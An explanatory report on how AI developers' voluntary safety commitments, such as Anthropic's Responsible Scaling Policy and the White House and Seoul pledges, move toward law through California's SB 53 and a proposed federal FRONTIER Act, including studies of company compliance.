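# How AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments Become Law

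## The steps from a company's safety practice to a law

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that an AI developer makes, alone or with others, without a statute requiring it. Since 2023, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) have made many promises to test models for severe dangers before release, guard them against theft and misuse, and publish the test results. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written some of these practices into law, a process called codification, but most remain voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes only "a few jurisdictions" as beginning to turn such practices into legal requirements.

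Safety frameworks have moved further toward becoming law than any other company safety practice. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. It usually consists of if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

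### Who does the work

Safety teams inside the companies start the process by running tests, debating what counts as a dangerous result and drafting the safety framework. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the framework. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has departed from it.

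Policy staff present the company's position to governments and choose when to do so. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company has a commercial reason to ask for a law that requires what it already does, because its rivals must then bear the cost too. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of California's statute "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow".

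Outside evaluators test models and sometimes supply ideas for safety policies. One participant's account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes working with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and pitch it. Government institutes do similar testing, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense, though that could change slightly. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a draft House bill would have had developers report accidents to the American centre.

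Advocacy groups can propose making companies' safety practices compulsory. The California Legislature's analysis of the state's 2025 law lists three such groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. It lists no AI company, although the practice began at the companies.

Legislators then decide what becomes law. Regulators receive the reports and bring the cases, though these two jobs may fall to different offices. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, but only the Attorney General can sue.

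### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A promise about AI safety can take six forms. What separates them is how hard it is to get out of the promise.

| Instrument | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The company's managers or board | Whatever the company decides |
| Public promise | The company, in public view | Criticism and lost trust |
| Joint pledge | The signatories, any of whom can walk away | Criticism, including from the host government |
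| Executive order | The sitting president, alone | Officials answer to the president; companies answer only where the order rests on a valid legal power |
| Code of practice | The authority that oversees it | The signatory loses an easy way to prove that it obeys the underlying law |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines or lawsuits |

The steps are ranked by durability, not by how much they require of companies, so an internal policy can be stricter than a statute that ranks above it. A valid executive order has the force of law and a code of practice is voluntary, but the order ranks lower because one signature can end it. The code is backed by a statute that stays in place whether or not a company signs the code.

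An internal policy often becomes a public promise when the company publishes it. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. Between September 2023 and July 2026 the company issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. It made a large rewrite in February 2026, which nobody outside the company had to agree to. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes no unconditional commitment to the latter.

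Anthropic also handles breaches largely internally. If an employee reports one, the company commits to investigate, correct what it finds, and tell the board if there is a material safety risk. It "may" then tell the public. An outside party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

Anthropic must publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so outsiders can at least see when the company weakens its commitments and object. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, did so after the February rewrite in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI preferred that Anthropic be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

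A joint pledge brings in rival companies and usually a government host, but the host can do little to a signatory that falls short. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024. The account is second-hand, and they may have given access later, but the episode still shows how weak the remedy is. When a journalist asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it answered that the agreements reached at the next summit spoke for themselves.

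The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI works differently because it is backed by binding law. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a company may sign the code and use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that declines to sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

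Once a commitment is written into a statute, a company can be fined for breaking it. California's law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. That is modest for the developers with the heaviest duties under the law. They have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

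### Why an executive order can vanish with a president

An executive order is an appealing way to give a company's promise some official force because a US president can act on AI within days, whereas Congress may take years or never act. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. It does not expire when the president who signed it leaves office. Its weakness is that any later president can revoke it immediately with a new order, for any reason and without the other branches' approval.

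Richards gives an example from labor policy, where three presidents in a row reversed a rule after taking over from the other party. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

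On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it provided for developers to share information about model safety with the government, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to a formal notice to Congress, The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

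The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that the Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend statutes alone. Only a new law can do that, and it needs a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can give an executive order the same protection by copying its terms into law. It did this with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute.

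A law does not lapse when a president leaves office, but legislatures can amend it and courts can strike it down. A federal law can also displace state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption, and under its own terms California's act does not apply where that happens. Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that displacing those laws would still generally take an act of Congress.

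### Six steps, and one practice that has taken them

The way from a habit inside one company to a legal duty on all of its competitors has six steps.

1. Write the practice down. The text has to be precise enough for a stranger to tell whether the company kept to it.
2. Sign jointly. Rivals make the same promise, so that keeping it costs nobody a lead.
3. Persuade. Companies, evaluators and advocates bring lawmakers evidence that the danger is real and that the practice is workable.
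4. Choose a form. The same promise can go into an order, a code or a statute, with the consequences described above.
5. Enact. A legislature passes the text, usually after bargaining over whom it covers and what a breach costs.
6. Check. Somebody finds out whether companies obey, and whether obeying makes any difference.

These steps do not always happen in order, and they sometimes fail. Advocates can start drafting a bill before rival companhave signed anything, and a company may rewrite its framework long after a law has passed. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, explains that it had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, it could use this as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were too ambiguous. Models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them, and the company's own uncertainty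 weakened its case to others.

Publishing a safety framework has gone from a company practice to a state law. Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023. On May 21, 2024, the British government published the joint pledge made at the Seoul summit as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, two years and ten days after Anthropic published its policy. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House of Representatives and referred to committee on July 23, 2026.

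The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same verbs in the same order and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The phrase "comply with" matters most because it makes it unlawful for a company to depart from a text it wrote for itself.

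Anthropic claims that the principles behind the voluntary standards helped to inform early AI policy, including California's. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, but there is also evidence from the legislature. Its findings at the start of the act state that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Lawmakers clearly knew of the practice and built on it, though it is harder to say whether they would have written a similar law without it.

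### Two tests of success

The statute test is whether the duty exists in binding law. The text of an act and the date it takes effect are usually enough to decide this.

The conduct test is whether the duty changes what companies do. Applying it requires a comparison with what they would have done without the duty, which nobody can observe directly. The best available evidence is whether companies that used to publish nothing begin to publish, whether the documents become more specific, and whether a company that would like to drop a practice finds that it can't.

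A practice can pass the statute test but fail the conduct test. For example, a developer that published a framework in 2024 could post the same document under a new title once the law takes effect. It would meet a real legal duty without changing what it does. A vague framework can have the same result. California's act requires large developers to describe how they set their danger thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds, so a framework too loose for any test result to violate may still satisfy much of the law. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Brookings lists as an open question whether the required reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

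Anthropic now has separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its voluntary policy. As a result, the document a state can enforce may not be the one that contains the company's most demanding promises.

A voluntary policy may also change a company's conduct before any statute requires it. In May 2025, before California had a law, Anthropic applied stricter protections to some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it did this work because its own policy required it, but the evidence for this is the company's word.

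The conduct test relies on the company's word, a persistent problem that explains why the federal bill provides for outside checkers. The yearly audit would establish whether a developer followed its framework, but that is of limited use if the framework requires little. The sponsors therefore propose that, for the very largest developers, independent organisations licensed by the government would also judge whether the framework and the protections behind it are good enough (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

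## Writing a safety practice down so that it can be checked

An auditor can hold a company only to what the company has written down, so the wording of a safety framework limits every later step. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea of such frameworks with METR, then called ARC Evals, in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and METR published a general proposal for all developers a week later. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's February 2026 rewrite.

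According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy has five parts: limits (the observations that would indicate that it is unsafe to build more capable models), protections, evaluation, response (a readiness to pause if protections fall behind) and accountability to outsiders. METR gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from taking the model weights. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse by users, it would not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and build no more such models until its security improved.

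OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. The order of events is consistent with that claim, though nobody can know what the other two companies would have done without Anthropic's policy.

### The prototype argument and its critics

Karnofsky wanted frameworks to make regulation easier to write. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requiring a protection is politically and practically easier for lawmakers if many developers already use it or agree that it matters. Company practice would be the minimum for regulation if political will turned out to be strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak. METR added that frameworks would give regulators people to hire who had run the tests and knew where they went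 wrong.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer frameworks as a substitute for law. After some readers worried that its proposal would suggest otherwise, METR edited it in October 2023. It had originally called the frameworks "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, wording preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. In the edited version, METR claimed only that wide adoption of good frameworks would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual.

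*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects critics' objections that the frameworks were poor risk management. The frameworks use a model's capability as a stand-in for risk, whereas several critics wanted companies to state in numbers how much risk they would accept and to trace how harm could occur. Critics also found the thresholds too vague to trigger anything reliably. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which two careful readers could apply differently. Since each company used its own scale, outsiders could not compare the frameworks.

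METR had expected the first versions to be rough and hoped that outside criticism would improve them. Karnofsky goes further in his reply. He thinks that nobody understands AI risk well enough to write detailed rules that would make a company with no interest in safety behave well, and that a rigid rule can commit a company to the wrong protection. These are reasonable grounds for leaving future protections open, but weaker grounds for keeping thresholds vague for models that a company is releasing now.

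Pistillo proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into smaller skills that a model would need first. Companies could test for these more easily and would all use the same list. Until such a list exists, there is a practical case for working with existing frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Rost includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

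### What goes into a framework

A framework starts with a list of dangers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Beyond these, the lists differ. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere, which develops models for businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list in February 2026, and GovAI found no explanation in the new policy.

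For each danger, the company describes the capability that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI defines two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one. Fixing the comparison at 2021 is good drafting, because otherwise the baseline would rise every year as ordinary tools improved. But whoever reads the test results must still decide what counts as "meaningful" help.

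A company testing a model has to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test will find little. Researchers call this capability elicitation. The company also has to decide how often to test. Anthropic found that running a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements made teams prioritize frequency, so in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months' worth. It kept a separate trigger for large increases in training.

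Protections come in two kinds because there are two ways to misuse a model. One is to ask it for help. Companies guard against this with classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), limits on access, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. The other is to steal the weights and run the model without filters. Anthropic put much of its effort against theft into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

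The framework also has to name who decides, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI those people belong to the company's own governance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in February, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk assessment and any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm.

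The last part is the amendment clause, which can undo all the others. An outsider who wants to check Anthropic's conduct on a given day must first find out which of the nine versions of its policy applied. METR's *Published company policies* makes this easier by listing each version separately.

### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Pistillo quotes British government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. This is a useful test, and many promises fail it. Under Amazon's framework, for example, when evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". Other parts of the framework add detail, including conditions for holding back a release, but this sentence alone gives an outsider almost nothing to check. The table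 shows one way to rewrite the sentence for biological weapons, using illustrative numbers.

| Part | Amazon's sentence | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The development team | The chief security officer |
| Trigger | Evaluations show that the model has crossed the threshold | Novices using the model complete at least 10% more steps of a harmless stand-in task than novices using only the internet, or the company has not finished such a trial |
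| Action | Apply appropriate safeguards | Withhold the model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get answers to 20 forbidden questions and has got none |
| Deadline | None | Before anyone outside the company gets access |
| Evidence | None | The trial's method and results and the outside team's signed report, published on the day of release |

The second half of the trigger matters most because it determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a promise takes effect only when tests demonstrate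 danger, a model could go without stronger protection for that whole period. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections because it could not rule the danger out. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was real.

Precision has drawbacks too. Karnofsky warns that when staff find a rule unreasonable, they may work to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. A fixed test can also go out of date. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. This allows better judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to catch a mistake. A company could make mistakes somewhat easier to catch by publishing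 its chosen tests and pass marks for each model before running them.

### How the published frameworks compare

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one in the joint pledge at Seoul but had not published it. METR compared the twelve frameworks by checking each for nine elements and quoting the relevant passages.

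| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Protections at deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
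| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | None |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Full capability elicitation is the least common element, and the thresholds depend on it, because a company that doesn't test its model thoroughly may never find that the model has crossed one.

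METR's count records whether an element is present, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. xAI, for instance, gets credit for thresholds, although its framework describes measures the company "may utilize". The count can also go out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced about two months later.

Groups that graded the frameworks' quality were more critical. Pistillo reports low marks from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and from Alaga and colleagues in 2024. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, wanted frameworks to describe the scenarios in which harm could occur. These judgements date from when METR's comparison covered only three companies, so they don't show whether the nine later frameworks are better or worse.

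### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had earlier promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop training or releasing models if its protections fell behind.

The text had always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

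Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the general pledge. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and outsiders would have even less.

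The change left existing protections in place. It affected what Anthropic would do for more capable models, including a much higher security standard meant to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. That standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the stricter requirements alone, citing a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Governments had also moved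 slowly, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the federal level.

Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, adds that its leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, admitting this would have forced a pause that he thought would hurt the company and achieve little. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that protections were on track. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but the policy he describes gave the people measuring the danger a reason not to find it. He had been pushing to change it since February 2025.

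In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and a published roadmap of safety goals on which it would grade itself. The reports must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These promises require less of Anthropic than a pause would, but some are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, though not whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold.

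GovAI's first reaction was rather negative but became more positive after a closer look. It had already thought a pause unlikely, and it accepted that competition was a real problem. But it argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would not cause the same alarm. It also faulted Anthropic for letting people believe that the old pledge was binding, which Karnofsky concedes was the company's responsibility. GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing especially capable models.

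The distrust began before version 3.0. When Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's stricter protections in 2025, there was already a forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

### Whether revision is a defect

Karnofsky sees revision as part of the design. He thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known how hard it would be to change. Other companies seem to have wanted the freedom to revise too, since all twelve frameworks provide for updates. Probably few companies would have accepted permanent limits on a technology that was changing this fast, though the provisions for updates don't prove that.

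METR's proposal also let a developer continue past its own limits if rivals made this necessary and it had exhausted other ways to reduce the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it would have had to make that admission. Karnofsky considered using the escape clause and decided against it. He expected that nobody would respond to the warning and that other developers would conclude that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

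He may be right about how people would have reacted. But because the company amended the text early, it did not have to make the one disclosure that METR had attached to this kind of retreat.

Some of Anthropic's revisions corrected mistakes. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protections, because it had concluded that the level it first chose did not require them. In February 2026 it stopped promising to adopt stronger protections alone, although it still believed that the industry needed them. Both changes went through the same internal approval. A better amendment clause would treat them differently. It could let a company correct or strengthen its framework at once, but require 60 days' public notice and a published outside opinion before it weakened a protection, so that critics had time to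 object.

The revision also affects which practices lawmakers can write into law. Karnofsky observes that regulation can much more easily require what developers already do than what none of them does. In his view, the most promising laws so far largely require companies to have a framework, and none comes close to requiring a pause under set conditions. By withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic made such a requirement harder to present as existing practice. Karnofsky hopes regulators will instead conclude that they cannot leave the matter to companies if even a willing one says it cannot keep the risk low by itself.

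## Getting competing companies to make the same commitment

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for withdrawing its general pledge to pause. A joint pledge is supposed to remove that reason. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one spends an extra month testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. It loses a month of sales if the other company skips the tests, but neither falls behind if both run them. Each company would still do best by breaking the promise while its rival kept it, so a company's promise reassures its competitor only if somebody can check whether the company keeps it.

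### Why rivals sign

Companies sign for their reputation as well as from fear of being undercut. After six developers signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

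Signing can also give a company a say in later rules. In the first joint pledge, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Officials who later define adequate testing will probably start from the standards the industry has already written.

Companies may also hope that a pledge will make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea economically. Organising and lobbying for a law is costly, so people who want one will do it only if the law would improve matters by more than the campaign costs. In a simplified example, a strict law is worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it costs 30, for a net gain of 70. If companies volunteer measures worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of the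 campaign.

The public is better off in this example because it gets measures worth 75 without a campaign, compared with 70 after one. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, counting the cost of influencing policy. They also found that American firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. But this result depends on companies delivering the 75. If the public cannot check a pledge, it may give up the campaign in return for much less.

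*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the political half of the argument through experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments concerned pollution, and they measured what people wanted rather than what legislatures then did. Still, they suggest that a joint pledge is better at putting off a law when all of a company's rivals have joined, which is also what makes the pledge attractive to companies.

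Voluntary action can also make regulation more likely. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the model, explains in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that a company that meets a standard by itself shows regulators that the standard is cheaper to meet than they feared. The company may even want a law. The chemical maker DuPont, for example, benefited from a ban on refrigerants that it was ready to replace. Lyon therefore distinguishes an industry acting together to avoid regulation from a firm acting alone to gain an advantage over its rivals.

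The record only partly fits that reasoning, which implies that Anthropic's own framework should have encouraged legislation and the joint pledges should have discouraged it. California made frameworks compulsory 16 months after companies jointly promised them at Seoul, while Congress was still debating the matter in late 2026. A joint pledge also shows lawmakers that even reluctant companies think they can afford what it requires.

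Governments hosted all three of the main AI pledges. Lyon also warns that US officials tend to create voluntary programmes of this kind when political resistance rules out anything stronger, and that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a voluntary programme to follow the bill's defeat.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish a report with each significant new model. The companies did not settle who would audit them or hold them accountable (Fortune, 2023).

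The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The pledge does not specify whether a state law counts, or whether a company may drop all eight promises once regulation covers two of them. These questions have mattered since January 2026, when California's law took effect. That law deals with catastrophic risk and does not cover, for example, the companies' promise to use AI against climate change.

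The voluntary commitments were weaker than Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew them when Trump revoked the order. To find out whether companies kept them, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement.

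The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models inside and outside the company | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
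| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks automatically |
| Report on models' abilities and limits | 64% | All 16 described abilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
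| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues report an average score for the security of model weights of 17% in their summary, where 11 companies score zero, and 23% in their detailed results, where ten do. The averages differ because of Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers know, develops no frontier models. Palantir gets all three points by default in the detailed results but zero in the summary. With either average, security of model weights scores lowest of the eight promises.

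Default points also flatter the overall average. Palantir got seven of its 14 points for promises that did not apply to it.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights, since that could help thieves. Nvidia's zero on weight security could mean that its security was weak or that it was strong but undisclosed. Salesforce disclosed 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for them because it did not show that they covered the dangers in the pledge. Still, for each indicator on weight security, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

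High scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. If so, its higher scores partly reflect what those companies were already doing. The researchers also describe an earlier MIT Technology Review survey, which six of the first seven signatories answered. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting.

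### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date, so outsiders could check whether the frameworks had appeared. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the pledge drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

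Each signatory agreed to assess its models before release, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government's published text also lists all eight White House promises as best practices, which extended them to companies such as Samsung and Zhipu AI that had not made them in Washington.

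The pledge has two large exceptions. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons when it withdrew its general pledge to pause, but it is doubtful that the second exception covers such a withdrawal.

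Signatories had until the Paris summit of February 10–11, 2025, to publish their frameworks, according to Pistillo. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 still had not done so about ten months later. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Based on a comparison with METR's list of published frameworks, the other five were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

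The 12 companies that published frameworks are the best evidence that a joint pledge can change conduct. Three had frameworks before Seoul, and the other nine published their first afterwards. Some of the nine might have done so anyway, because customers and regulators were asking similar questions. Even so, outsiders can now read and criticise the frameworks of nine companies that previously had none.

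It is much harder to establish whether they follow the text. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, gave them low marks, and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. An outside review could help, but the Seoul text requires only internal accountability. When *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* appeared in May 2025, the most notable companies to have promised an outside review of their compliance were Anthropic and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates.

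### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign it.

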